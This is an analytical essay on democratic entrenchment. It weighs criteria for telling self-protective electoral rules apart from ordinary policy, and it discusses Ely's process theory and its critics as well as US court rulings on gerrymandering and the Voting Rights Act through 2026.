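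Social Security is the standard example. Before it existed, older Americans were not an especially active or powerful political group. The programme gave them benefits to defend and more resources to defend them with, and politicians came to believe that cutting it would end their careers. President Franklin Roosevelt had planned on this, boasting that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

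Whether that makes the programme entrenched depends on why it has lasted. If most Americans have kept wanting public pensions, it is no more entrenched than the law against murder. If people came to like the programme by living with it, or saved less because they counted on it, the majority still supports it, though the programme itself helped to create that support. Levinson and Sachs take voters' preferences as given, so for them the programme is entrenched only if organised pensioners are blocking a change that most people want. That seems the right choice, since the alternative is to call a policy undemocratic because people tried it and found that it worked.

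Laws about unions are closer to the line between ordinary policy and entrenchment. From the late 1930s the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a union federation, tried to break the conservative hold on the Southern Democrats by registering voters and paying their poll taxes. In Huntsville, Alabama, a town of about 13,500 people, it paid the poll taxes of 4,000 workers, and the incumbent congressman lost. Southern legislatures responded with labour laws. A Texas law of 1943 stopped unions from using dues to build up political funds and banned their political contributions. Conservative Democrats also disliked unions for economic reasons, so the law had both a political and an economic purpose.

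Wisconsin's 2011 law fits the same pattern. The Republican leader of the state senate said that without the unions' money Barack Obama would have a much harder time getting elected. According to Levinson and Sachs, the law also exempted every union that had endorsed the Republican governor. Within two years the share of the state's public employees with union representation fell from 53.4 to 37.6 per cent.

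There is no neutral union law against which to measure a change. Democrats in Illinois, California, Oregon and Iowa extended union rights to new groups of public workers, who could then be expected to help Democrats. But keeping the existing law also benefits somebody. And if stronger unions bring people to the polls whom officials had previously kept away, a pro-union law can both protect the party that passed it and make the government more responsive to the majority.

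Naturalisation raises a further problem because it helps decide who belongs to the majority. The legal scholars Adam Cox and Eric Posner argue that the Federalists lengthened the waiting period for citizenship in 1798 partly to stop immigrants from voting their opponents, the Jeffersonians, into power. The Federalists lost the election of 1800 anyway, and the Jeffersonians restored the five-year period in 1802. Parties have also tried to add immigrant voters. In 1845 a congressional investigation found that Democratic machines in the cities were naturalising thousands of immigrants just before elections. An observer cannot settle either dispute by asking what most voters want, because the parties disagree about who should be able to vote.

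Levinson and Sachs doubt that entrenchment has clear boundaries. Every decision to fight a war, build a railway or borrow money leaves later governments with different choices. They also doubt that formal entrenchment is worse than the functional kind. Formal entrenchment is easier to spot, but if courts forbid it, politicians may distort policy to get the same protection. For example, a government that wants to protect its climate policy might choose tradable permits over a simple carbon tax, because companies that have paid for permits will fight to keep the scheme.

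Their doubts are more convincing about policies than about people in office. They treat entrenching a policy and entrenching a party as substitutes, because a governing party can protect a tax either by making it impossible to repeal or by making itself impossible to vote out. But a party that cannot be voted out protects all its decisions, including future ones, whereas an unrepealable tax protects only one. Voters also cannot remove that party for corruption or incompetence.

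### Constitutions, courts and central banks

Democracies entrench some things on purpose. A constitution sets limits that an ordinary majority cannot change. Governments make central banks independent because politicians facing an election are tempted to demand policies that cause inflation later. Independent courts enforce earlier political agreements even when a new majority opposes them.

These institutions can also serve a party. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalists used their last weeks in power to enlarge the federal courts and fill them with loyal judges who would serve for life. Thomas Jefferson complained that they had "retired into the judiciary as a stronghold". The constitutional scholars Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson call this practice "partisan entrenchment". Its effects can last a long time. According to *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint*,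 liberals have not had a working majority on the U.S. Supreme Court since 1969.

General support at the time of adoption might make such arrangements acceptable. A rule that needs a supermajority to pass is harder for a narrow faction to impose, and a supermajority may also make better decisions. General support distinguishes a constitution from a two-thirds clause that 51 legislators pass just before leaving office. But it cannot be sufficient, because a very popular party could then claim a right to stay in power after losing its popularity.

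Another condition is ignorance of who will benefit. People who fix the length of a term of office for the next century cannot know whose terms they are shortening, so they have reason to choose a length they would accept in opposition. Equal representation of states in the U.S. Senate fails this condition because the small states knew they would benefit. Posner and Vermeule note that these states wanted the guarantee entrenched.

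The third is a realistic path to repeal. The Senate rule does badly here too, because the Constitution exempts it from ordinary amendment. *The New Countermajoritarian Difficulty* argues that the Senate and the Electoral College now help a shrinking minority of voters exert substantial control over national government. A central bank whose independence rests on an ordinary statute does better, because a majority can end that independence, though investors may make the decision expensive.

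These conditions also explain why entrenching an election date or a right to criticise the government seems unobjectionable. Such entrenchment constrains whoever is in office and makes it easier for everyone else to replace them.

### Comparing the markers

An observer who suspects entrenchment could look for intent, effect, self-dealing, an obstacle to repeal, or signs that the government can no longer lose an election. Which of the six cases count as entrenchment depends on which of these criteria the observer uses.

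| Measure | Did its makers mean to prevent change? | Did change become harder? | Did they seek an electoral advantage? | Could a simple majority repeal it? | Could incumbents still lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | On paper | Rarely |
| Two-thirds bicycle clause | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Social Security | Yes | Disputed | Perhaps, through popularity | Yes | Yes |
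| Wisconsin union law | Apparently | Probably | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Naturalization Act of 1798 | In part | Briefly | In part | Yes, and it did | Yes, and they did |
| Independent central bank | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually | Yes |

Testing for intent gives false positives, because Roosevelt's boast would make Social Security count as entrenchment. It also gives false negatives. Levinson and Sachs see no sign that the designers of Medicare, the American health programme for older people, planned to make it untouchable, but it seems just as hard to cut as Social Security. Intent is also difficult to prove, because politicians seldom admit it. In the 1990s, Republican activists wrote openly that limits on lawsuits would deprive the Democrats of donations from trial lawyers, while elected Republicans kept quiet about it.

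A policy's effect on who wins next is a poor marker of entrenchment, because almost everything a government does has some such effect and the marker would give many false positives. It can also miss an attempt that hasn't worked yet. Nobody can predict these effects well either. In the United States, Social Security turned its recipients into a powerful lobby, whereas the welfare programme for poor families seems to have discouraged its recipients from political activity and was easy to cut.

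*Self-dealing* distinguishes the poll tax from the central bank, which takes a tool away from incumbents. But after the Civil War, Republicans in Congress gave Black Southerners the vote partly because they expected to gain by it. A test based only on self-dealing would count that as entrenchment, even though it opened the political process to people who had been shut out. The test would also miss the bicycle clause, which helps nobody get elected.

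One marker of entrenchment is that a measure is hard to reverse. If a measure counts as reversible whenever a simple majority of legislators may repeal it, the poll tax wrongly passes as ordinary policy. The test should also count the people the measure excluded, by considering whether the electorate as it stood before the poll tax could have voted it out. Even then, the marker gives a false positive for protected election dates, which are hard to repeal for good reason.

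One marker of entrenchment is whether incumbents can lose an election and would leave office if they did. A popular government may win for decades without entrenching itself, so a long run of victories doesn't show that it can't lose. A more worrying problem is that the marker can miss entrenchment, as in the imaginary Ohio case, where the parties still take turns in office while the poor have no vote. The marker also detects entrenchment late, since a government may take many steps to protect itself from defeat before the first election it cannot lose.

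The combination of criteria that best fits the cases is self-dealing plus a question about means. A measure is entrenchment if it helps those who adopted it stay in office, and does so by making it harder for other people to vote, organise or stand for election rather than by winning their support. Its severity depends on reversibility, meaning whether the voters and organisations that existed before the measure could still undo it at the next election.

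The poll tax fails every part of the test. Social Security helped Democrats by giving people something they wanted, so it is ordinary policy. So is giving the vote to people who will probably be grateful for it. A central bank normally gives incumbents no advantage, and neither does the bicycle clause. The clause entrenches a policy but not a government, and whether it is acceptable depends on how much support it had and how people could escape from it. The 1798 Act was an attempt at entrenchment, though a mild one, since the existing voters reversed it within four years.

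A test that favours measures adding voters can miss entrenchment, because a government can choose to add only its own supporters. In 1864 Republicans in Congress admitted Nevada as a state when it had about 40,000 people, and it reliably sent Republicans to Washington for decades. They refused to admit Utah, which leaned Democratic and had seven times the population. Nevada's admission looks like an extension of representation when considered alone, so the observer also has to ask who had an equal or better claim and was left out.

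Intent is most useful as supporting evidence, especially when a measure treats a government's supporters and opponents differently. Wisconsin could defend its limits on collective bargaining as a way to control its budget, and voters could still elect a legislature that would restore the old law. But budget control does not explain why the law exempted unions that had backed the governor. That exemption is the strongest evidence of entrenchment in the law, and a court or an official could object to it without taking a view on how much power public unions should have.

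Even when each new measure looks mild, it is necessary to ask whether incumbents can still lose under the system as a whole, because mild measures can add up, as they did in Hungary after 2010.

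## Can process be separated from substance?

An observer who complains that a government has made it harder for other people to vote needs some idea of who should be able to vote. Few people mind that five-year-olds can't vote, but most would object if a government took the vote from everyone over seventy. Ely wanted judges to protect the political process and leave society's values to politicians. But deciding who should be able to vote already looks like a choice of values. If it is, judges who enforce a fair process are making the kind of choice Ely said they had no authority to make.

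In *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980), a short essay on Ely's book, the American constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe argued that rules about political participation rest on ideas about what a society owes each person, so nobody can apply them without making the controversial judgments that Ely hoped to leave to voters. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and others later made similar arguments.

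Dorf points out that people with opposite aims have used this objection. Tribe and Dworkin thought that because judges cannot avoid values even when they police elections, they may reason openly about values elsewhere too. Conservatives such as the judge Robert Bork inferred that courts should read vague constitutional clauses only as the people who adopted them did, and should not add procedural or substantive rights. So the objection could be correct without giving judges a reason to do more.

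### Prejudice and moral belief

Brest tried to show that lawyers can restate most claims about process as claims about values, and many claims about values as claims about process.

Ely told judges to be suspicious of a law that burdens a widely disliked group, and to uphold it only if it serves a substantial goal and fits that goal closely. The public dislikes burglars, but a law against burglary passes this test because it protects homes. Ely also thought that a legislature could punish homosexual acts if it sincerely believed them immoral. Brest replied that racists had also defended bans on interracial marriage as moral, and that some of them had meant it. Prejudiced people easily find moral reasons for their dislikes, so sincerity is no evidence that a belief is free of prejudice. But a judge can't reject every moral reason, because the law against burglary rests on one too, so she has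 to decide which moral beliefs to accept.

The treatment of convicted criminals raises the same difficulty. Long sentences and bad prison conditions probably result partly from hostility, and one can easily think of milder treatment that would protect the public about as well. A judge who demanded a close fit between the burden and the goal would have to strike down much of the penal system. Ely did not want that, and he could avoid it only by assuming that society may express dislike of criminals in ways that it may not express dislike of a race.

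Brest then translated in the other direction, using the abortion ruling that Ely had attacked. Texas had passed its ban in the mid-nineteenth century, when women could not vote, and the ban fell on women alone. Ely wanted judges to be suspicious of old laws that disadvantage women, because women had no part in making them. By that reasoning, courts should have struck down the ban, although a modern legislature could have passed it again. Ely could uphold the ban by deferring to the sincere belief that abortion is wrong, but the same deference would have upheld the bans on interracial marriage. Brest thought similar arguments would work against marijuana laws and school rules on boys' hair. He admitted that some claims about values are hard to translate this way, but he thought the choice of vocabulary was often a matter of "preference, happenstance, or tradition".

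These are good arguments, but they are mostly about prejudice. Brest chose not to discuss Ely's defence of the districting and voting rulings or his case for protecting political speech. He said less about blocked channels of political change. His main point there was that a theory of representation already requires a decision about "who ought to be included in the political community".

His example was *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Virginia's poll tax. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that poll taxes merely conflicted with current egalitarian ideas about how to organise a democracy. Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, more or less agreed, answering that ideas of equal treatment do change.

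This exchange is awkward for process theory if the poll tax is the plainest case of entrenchment, but Harlan and Douglas were discussing whether a democracy may ever charge people to vote. A critic of the Southern poll taxes didn't have to settle that question. Someone who saw nothing wrong with a voting fee in principle could still object to a ruling faction using one against voters who threatened its power.

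### Who loses in a fair contest?

Stone assumed in his footnote that "discrete and insular minorities" do badly in political bargaining. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, argued that the opposite is often true. He assumed that everybody can vote and that districts are equal, then asked which groups would still lose.

Two groups might each make up 12 per cent of the population, one whose members live, work and worship together and another whose members are scattered and seldom meet. Both would benefit from a lobby in Washington, but each member would benefit whether or not he paid for it, so he is tempted to let the others pay. In the close-knit group, neighbours notice who didn't contribute, and members can also show that they take the group seriously by giving money. Their churches and unions can pass messages cheaply and supply leaders whom people already trust.

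The close-knit group would have more influence even if its members were spread evenly across the country. If its leaders could sway only a tenth to a fifth of them, they would still control 1 to 2 per cent of the vote in every congressional district, which few politicians would give up lightly. If the members lived near one another, they could expect to be a majority or a decisive bloc in 20 to 30 districts. American farmers and steelmakers have used this kind of advantage for decades to win subsidies and tariffs at the expense of a scattered majority.

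Ackerman made a related argument about groups whose members can conceal their identity. A Black American could not escape prejudice by hiding his race, so he had good reason to complain about it publicly. A gay American in 1985 could often keep his sexuality secret, and had to accept the risks of disclosing it before he could campaign. This made it harder for political organisers to recruit gay people. Ackerman expected women, gay people and the poor to have stronger complaints about political bargaining in future than the racial and religious minorities Stone had in mind.

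Ackerman allowed for an exception. Suppose a congressman is 20 votes short on a bill that his district badly needs, and 25 minority representatives are willing to trade. If his voters would rather lose the bill than see him deal with those representatives, the minority's seats are worthless. But prejudice produces that result only when it is very intense and common to a great many districts. With 21 Black members in the House in 1984, Ackerman doubted that this was still a good general description of Congress.

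His analysis makes it harder to claim that a court is only correcting the process. A judge who says that a group has received less than its fair share has to compare it with an imaginary group of the same size without its unfair handicaps. She must therefore decide which handicaps are unfair, because being poor or badly organised hurts a group in politics, but so does having an idea that few people like.

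The concept of prejudice does not separate process from substance either. Ackerman wrote that "one person's 'prejudice' is, notoriously, another's 'principle'". A defender of Ely might call legislators prejudiced if they never seriously considered the other side. Ackerman tested this definition with an imaginary group of conservative lawyers who sincerely believe, on elaborate legal grounds, that the Constitution should no longer include the ruling against segregated schools. He expected most members of Congress to dismiss them with a slogan. Closed-mindedness is common on every side of politics, so it cannot distinguish racism from other views, and a court that treats racism differently is relying on the judgment that racism is wrong.

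More recent litigation supports his argument. According to *Polarization, Victimization, and Judicial Review*, groups across the political spectrum, including opponents of affirmative action, now ask American courts for protection, arguing that politics treats them unfairly. Nearly any losing group can make that claim, and a judge cannot choose among them without deciding which deserved to do better.

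Despite his criticism, Ackerman accepted Stone's paragraph on laws that restrict the political process, and he called it obvious that excluding minorities from political life is unconstitutional. He and Brest mainly undermined Ely's account of prejudice, so someone who wants only to recognise entrenchment can accept much of both their arguments.

### Two ideas of democracy

Dworkin's objection does apply to entrenchment, because it concerns what counts as a democratic process. The majoritarian conception, as he called it, defines democracy as a community doing what most of its members want, or would want if they were well informed. His preferred "constitutional" conception requires institutions to treat every member as an equal, and gives a majority no special claim to rule where they don't. When a court strikes down a popular law that degrades a minority, a majoritarian sees a loss for democracy,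 though perhaps one worth accepting, while Dworkin saw no loss at all.

Public opinion doesn't settle which conception of democracy Ely should have used. Dorf thinks there is a good case that Americans hold the constitutional one, because they have lived for so long with judges who enforce substantive limits on government. But he also thinks they may value both "democracy" and "rights" without a clear idea of either.

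Ely had a deeper reason for favouring democracy. He was a utilitarian, and he thought voting was connected to the aim of satisfying as many people as possible. But he mentioned this only in the endnotes of his book and said that nothing depended on it. Dorf argues that Ely could not have used it anyway, because he had mocked the idea of judges deciding cases by their favourite philosophers ("We like Rawls, you like Nozick. We win, 6-3."), and the same objection applies to a judge who prefers Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.

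These disagreements affect real electoral rules, and in some of them each side can describe its own position as the fair process.

Supporters of a ban on voting by prisoners say that people who seriously break the law may forfeit, for a time, their say in making it. Opponents answer that few people live more completely under the government's power than prisoners do, and that it is dangerous to let a government remove voters by convicting them. Ely required a very good reason for any exclusion. Whether forfeiture is a good enough reason depends on what punishment is for and whether a person can lose citizenship by behaving badly.

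Non-citizens who live in a country for years pay its taxes and obey its laws, but politicians lose little by ignoring them. Ackerman treated them as the prototype of a group excluded from politics and thought courts should protect them. Court protection would not give them a vote, though, and many people believe that a political community may decide who its members are and that a resident who wants to vote should first become a citizen.

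Majority rule cannot settle who should have the vote, because the result depends on who is counted. Suppose a country has 80 adult citizens and 20 adult non-citizens, and 45 citizens oppose extending the vote to non-citizens, while the other 35 citizens and all the non-citizens support it. The proposal loses by 45 to 35 if only citizens count, and wins by 55 to 45 if all adult residents do.

Excluding sixteen-year-olds from voting is less worrying than excluding people by race, because sixteen-year-olds will get the vote when they are older. Ely suggested that legislators may judge the young more fairly because they were once young themselves, though he added that some older people think the young should have it as rough as they did. Campaigners for a lower voting age point out that sixteen-year-olds will live longest with the results of an election, while opponents doubt that most are ready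 to vote. Austria lets people vote at sixteen and many other democracies wait until eighteen, but it would be odd to say that either group has blocked political change.

Strict voter identity checks can stop impersonators from cancelling honest votes, but honest votes are also lost when officials turn away eligible voters who lack the right card. Supporters of strict checks give more weight to fraud or to public confidence in the count, while opponents give more weight to eligible voters who stay home or leave without voting.

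Ely's treatment of stereotypes helps with part of this problem. He worried about a legislature that imposes a crude rule believing it will wrongly burden 500 people when the true number is 1,000, because that legislature has given no weight to 500 of them. His concern gives a legislature considering voter identification a reason to count the eligible voters who lack the required card. But a correct count wouldn't settle how many would be too many, or how many fraudulent votes the law must prevent to justify turning away one eligible person.

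People who favour limits on campaign spending say that a rich donor has far more influence than one vote should give him. Ackerman considered the influence of wealth the easiest case of unfair power in a formally equal democracy. Opponents say that spending limits restrict political speech, and that incumbents write the limits, which may hurt unknown challengers most.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court called an effort to neutralise the influence of wealth "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", but it let the government offer public money to candidates who give up private contributions. Ackerman found this inconsistent, since the subsidy serves the same egalitarian aim. Both sides of the campaign finance dispute want open channels of political change, but they disagree about whether a channel is open when nobody restricts it or only when people without money can also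 use it.

Process theory alone does not decide any of these five disputes. Ely's presumption in favour of participation supports letting more people vote, but it doesn't determine who belongs to the community, and it can support either side on campaign spending.

### Can the theory do without neutrality?

Dorf agrees that the text of the U.S. Constitution cannot prove Ely's theory. A constitution could devote pages to offices and elections and then state in one sentence that its fundamental principle is human dignity. Many of the U.S. Constitution's procedural clauses also make it harder for a national majority to act.

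Dorf defends Ely on different grounds, which he calls coherentist. On this approach, the best interpretation of a practice both fits the practice well and best justifies it. A conductor who prefers Bach can still recognise that a Mahler symphony calls for a romantic performance. Likewise, a person who would prefer a benevolent dictator can recognise that the U.S. Constitution is a charter for representative democracy. Dorf thinks a theory of fundamental values fits American practice about as well as Ely's theory does. The advantage of Ely's theory, if it has one, is its justification, because judges may be better at policing the rules of politics than at choosing society's values.

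This defence gives up neutrality and relies on convictions that Americans already share. That is a weakness, as Dorf acknowledges, because shared convictions can be terrible. In 1900, for example, racial segregation fitted the convictions of most white Americans. The defence also gives somebody who doesn't already value elections no reason to favour them. Dorf notes that disagreement about justice doesn't by itself lead to majority rule, since people who disagree could hand the decision to the best educated instead.

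Dorf also shows that Ely went too far in wanting constitutions to contain only procedures. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery, and slavery would still be wrong if slaves could vote. Brest had made a similar objection, using the example of a woman whom the law keeps out of a "man's job". Telling her that women could have voted the law down is little comfort if she did her best to defeat it and other women disagreed. Both examples refute the claim that a fair process is all anyone can ask of a government. They are weaker objections to the test for entrenchment, which was never meant to identify every kind of wrong.

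In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that some rights, such as free speech and assembly, are parts of the democratic process and not outside restraints on it. On his view, a majority that silences its opponents takes self-government away from them, and cannot defend this as an exercise of its own right to govern. Dahl's argument openly relies on a value, the right of people to govern themselves, but it limits the values involved by including only the rights that self-government needs. An honest count clearly qualifies, since voting is pointless without one. It is less clear whether an unlimited right to spend money on campaigns does. People can also disagree about how much of each right the process needs.

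Michael Klarman's *The Puzzling Resistance to Political Process Theory* (1991), whose title reverses Tribe's, praised Ely's "brilliant elaboration" of the theory, as Doerfler and Moyn record. Klarman's later work on entrenchment uses majority rule as its standard, so it does not depend on a theory of prejudice and avoids much of Brest's and Ackerman's criticism. It still relies on an assumption about who belongs to the electorate, so it cannot settle whether non-citizens or sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote.

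### The cases on which rival theories agree

People who disagree about whether sixteen-year-olds should vote can still agree that a president must not jail an opponent for running against him. A majoritarian objects because most voters might have wanted the opponent. Dworkin would object that the president has denied the opponent and her supporters equal standing as citizens. Someone who cares mainly about competition between parties objects because the president has removed a competitor. A utilitarian objects because leaders who can't be replaced have less reason to care whether people are satisfied.

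The same people would condemn a government that falsifies the count, postpones an election indefinitely, prosecutes critics for their criticism or strikes eligible voters from the roll because of how they vote. They could do so without agreeing on the ideal electorate, because in each case the government has prevented even the voters it recognises from choosing freely.

Brest would be right to say this core is not free of values. It assumes voters should be able to replace their rulers, and a believer in rule by priests or experts will reject that. But an elected incumbent can't easily reject it. If he says people should accept his tax rise because he won the election, he relies on the principle that winning an election gives someone the right to govern. He can't consistently deny that right to the person who beats him next time.

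The core is also smaller than it looks. The phrase "jailing an opponent for running" already includes the reason for the arrest, whereas a real government will say it jailed her for fraud, and some politicians do commit fraud. An observer has to find out whether prosecutors charge the government's allies for the same conduct, whether they showed any interest in her before she became a candidate, and whether an independent court has seen the evidence. These are difficult questions of fact, but people can investigate them without first agreeing on a theory of democracy. A candidate who promises to abolish elections is a harder case, because democrats who agree on all the facts would still disagree about him. Some would let the voters choose him, and others would say that no majority may take the vote away from the next one.

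A government could also avoid the clear cases and entrench itself through the disputed rules. The shared core gives some protection against this, because a rule can be open to reasonable disagreement while the way a government applies it is not. Suppose an identity law accepts the cards that the governing party's supporters usually carry and rejects equally reliable cards common among its opponents. Concern about fraud may justify checking identity, but it doesn't explain that choice of cards. The same objection applies to a ban on prisoner voting that covers only the offences for which opposition supporters are most often convicted.

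This core survives the objection, as does a way to detect partisan selection within disputed rules. Together they are much less than a full theory of democracy, and they leave some important laws undecided. If a voter identification law accepts every reliable card and applies to everyone but still stops more of one party's supporters from voting, people with different ideas of a fair election will disagree about it, and an observer who calls it entrenchment has taken a side in that disagreement.

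## Have courts been good at applying the test?

Ely's argument depends on a prediction that judges will police electoral rules more fairly than politicians do, because judges do not have to win elections. That prediction looked safe in 1980, since the Warren Court had recently made state legislators give up the unequal districts that kept many of them in office. American courts have since done much worse than he expected.

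Doerfler and Moyn think it refutes him. They accept that a judge with life tenure has no seat to lose in an election. But she may care a lot about which party wins, because she shares its ideas about how to run the country. They borrow the point from work by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes on the separation of powers. James Madison expected members of Congress to resist presidents in order to protect its power. In practice, members who agreed with the president mostly went along with him, because they cared more about what the government did than about which branch did it. Politicians also choose judges, and they have little reason to choose people who disagree with them.

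Doerfler and Moyn argue that what makes an election more democratic is one of the main things the parties disagree about, so even a judge acting in good faith can only give an ideological answer. Campaign spending is an example. When the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that corporations may spend freely on political speech, the majority and the dissenters both thought they were keeping political debate open.

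### Winning three seats out of five with 40 per cent of the vote

Partisan gerrymandering is a good test of Ely's prediction, because the legislators who draw the districts have an obvious interest in the result. Suppose a state has 500 voters in five districts of 100. The governing party has 200 supporters, the opposition has 300, and the governing party draws this map:

| District | Governing party | Opposition | Winner |
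|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 49 | Governing party |
| 2 | 51 | 49 | Governing party |
| 3 | 51 | 49 | Governing party |
| 4 | 24 | 76 | Opposition |
| 5 | 23 | 77 | Opposition |
| Total | 200 | 300 | Governing party, 3 seats to 2 |

In the first three districts the mapmaker has "cracked" the opposition, dividing its supporters so that they fall just short of a majority. In the other two he has "packed" them, so that they win by far more votes than they need. Everyone can vote, and the districts have equal populations, so the map satisfies the one-person, one-vote rule that ended malapportionment.

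Something is clearly wrong with this map, but the right result is harder to identify. If seats were proportional to votes, the governing party would win two. But if both parties' supporters were spread evenly across the state, every district would split 60 to 40 and the governing party would win none, even without any rigging.

The map is also fragile. If two of the governing party's voters changed sides in each of the first three districts, six people in all, the party would lose every seat. A more cautious mapmaker could put 60 supporters in each of those districts and leave 20 in each of the other two. The party would then keep its three seats even if nine of its voters in each defected. The more seats a party tries to win with the same voters, the more thinly it has to spread them, and in a bad year it can lose seats it used to hold safely. Americans call a map that fails this way a "dummymander".

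### The Supreme Court withdraws

In *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal judges could hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering, though it left the challenged map in place. By 2004, four conservative justices wanted federal courts to stop hearing these complaints because nobody had found a workable standard in 18 years. The four liberals disagreed, but as Doerfler and Moyn point out, they proposed three different standards. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who held the deciding vote, hoped someone would find a better one.

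The Supreme Court settled the question in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), which concerned one Republican map and one Democratic map. In North Carolina, Republican legislators had told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones. One of them explained that he did not think eleven Republican seats were possible, and added, "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats." The party won ten of the thirteen seats in 2016 with 53 per cent of the vote, and nine of the twelve seats decided in 2018 with 50 per cent.

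Maryland's Democrats set out to take a district that a Republican had held for nearly twenty years. They needed to move about 10,000 people out of it to equalise the population, but they moved about 360,000 voters out and 350,000 in. In each of the next four elections, Democrats won seven of the state's eight seats, though they never received more than 65 per cent of the vote.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, called both maps "highly partisan, by any measure" and accepted that such gerrymandering is incompatible with democratic principles. But he held that federal courts could do nothing about it. The Constitution does not entitle a party to seats in proportion to its votes, and Roberts saw no other neutral way to decide how many it should have. A judge might want more competitive districts, a fair share of safe seats for each party, or compact districts regardless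 of who wins them, and Roberts thought the choice between these aims was political. A judge who chose one would still need to decide how much partisanship was too much. Roberts suggested that opponents of gerrymandering turn to state courts, independent commissions or Congress.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for the four liberals, answered that judges could measure a map against the state's own rules. An expert in the North Carolina case had used a computer to generate 3,000 maps that followed the legislature's stated criteria, apart from partisan advantage, and applied votes from past elections to each. Every one of the 3,000 would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map, and 77 per cent would have elected three or four more. Kagan proposed that the Court start by holding that this much partisan advantage was too much. Her method does not assume that a party's share of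 seats should match its share of votes. Republicans win about 35 per cent of the vote in Massachusetts, but they live so evenly spread across the state that ordinary districts give them no seats, and Kagan would have left that result alone.

Doerfler and Moyn are not persuaded by her either. Rules about compactness and county lines still leave a legislature with many lawful maps, and it can now predict which party each one would help. They also doubt that people who disagree about politics will agree on which maps are extreme. This is a good reason for judges to stay out of close cases, but a weak one for leaving North Carolina's map in place, since the legislators announced their purpose and their map was more favourable to them than any of the 3,000 alternatives. Under Ely's test a restriction fails if the government's reason for it comes down to how people would vote, and these legislators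 had said that theirs did. In court the defendants also pointed to where each party's voters live and to the protection of incumbents, but the trial judges found that neither explained the map's effects. The map in *Rucho* therefore failed Ely's test, but five of the nine justices declined to strike it down.

The justices declined to help either Republicans in Maryland or Democrats in North Carolina, so the ruling did not openly favour a party, but its effects were less even. Doerfler and Moyn cite an Associated Press analysis which estimated that redistricting had won Republicans as many as 22 extra House seats in 2016.

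Roberts was right that some state courts could act. In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court had struck down a map under which Democrats won 5 of 18 seats in each of three successive elections, with between 45 and 51 per cent of the vote. This fits poorly with Ely's argument, because Pennsylvania's justices do not have life tenure and win their seats in partisan elections. It also gives little reason to hope that judges will rise above party, since most of the justices had been elected as Democrats and Republicans had drawn the map.

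### When judges side with party leaders

A court that refuses to act leaves existing entrenchment in place. Doerfler and Moyn argue that courts can also make entrenchment worse, particularly when the leaders of both parties agree with each other but many voters disagree with them.

Their examples concern how parties choose candidates. California's voters adopted a primary in which anyone could vote for any candidate, regardless of party. The parties sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck the system down. In 2008 the Court unanimously rejected a challenge to New York's use of party conventions to nominate candidates for certain judgeships. The woman who brought the case argued that party leaders controlled the conventions, and therefore also the judgeships in districts dominated by one party. Both parties' state organisations had defended the system.

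In 2016 a supporter of Bernie Sanders, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, sued over "superdelegates", officials who could back any candidate at the convention regardless of how people had voted. The supporter lost the case. But Sanders had done well enough in the primaries that the party needed his voters, and his allies negotiated a new rule that superdelegates would vote only if no candidate had won a majority of the ordinary delegates. Doerfler and Moyn see this as a sign that politicians may be easier to influence than judges, because politicians need votes.

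That remedy is available only to people whose votes the leaders need. From the 1920s to the 1940s, Texas Democrats kept Black and Hispanic voters out of the primaries that in practice decided the state's elections. Those voters had nothing to bargain with, and the Supreme Court finally ended the practice in 1944. Doerfler and Moyn reply that many national politicians had turned against such exclusions by then, so the justices were siding with one group of politicians against another. That may well explain why the justices acted, but it does not suggest that the excluded voters would have done better without the Court's intervention.

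### New maps and the Voting Rights Act

American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In August 2025 Texas redrew its districts early, at President Donald Trump's request, hoping to win five more seats for Republicans. California's Democrats responded with a map meant to win five more for their own party. The map required a change to the state constitution, which voters approved with 64 per cent of the vote. Several other states followed, more of them Republican than Democratic.

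In November 2025 a federal court blocked Texas's new map, finding that legislators had sorted voters by race. The Supreme Court voted six to three to let Texas use it anyway. The majority objected that the lower court had acted too close to the election and had not presumed that the legislators were acting in good faith. Ely advised nearly the opposite, because he thought incumbents' assurances about electoral rules deserved little weight. Two months later the justices also refused to block California's map, and none of them publicly dissented. They left both parties' maps in place, which counts against the idea that they simply help their own side.

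The Supreme Court went further in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) by narrowing a protection that Congress had created. In 1982 Congress amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover rules that leave minority voters with less opportunity to elect the representatives they want, whether or not anyone intended it. A federal judge held in 2022 that Louisiana's map probably violated section 2 because it lacked a second district with a Black majority. Louisiana then drew a map with a second such district, and opponents sued, arguing that the new map was a racial gerrymander.

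The Supreme Court agreed with the opponents in April 2026. In his opinion, which Barnett and Blackman (2026) excerpt in *Louisiana v. Callais*, Justice Samuel Alito complained that lower courts had sometimes used section 2 to force states into the racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids. The Court held that a state violates section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. States may still draw districts "to achieve partisan advantage".

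Because most Black voters in the South support Democrats, a legislature that breaks up a Black district can say that it was targeting Democrats. After *Callais*, that is a good answer to a section 2 claim, and under *Rucho* federal judges cannot object to the partisan motive. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reported that the justices split six to three along partisan lines and that the decision "all but guts" the Act. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* accuses the justices of undoing what Congress did in 1982.

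Alito's side also relies on an idea of fair process, that a government should not sort voters by race. His critics think a fair process has to give minority voters a real chance of electing someone. Ely's own theory could support either view, and Doerfler and Moyn say judges cannot settle this kind of disagreement neutrally. A court that can protect minorities from legislatures can also strike down laws that legislatures pass to help them. The Supreme Court already did this in 1883, when it struck down a federal law that guaranteed Black Americans equal treatment in places such as inns and on public transport. Congress did not repair much of the damage until 1964.

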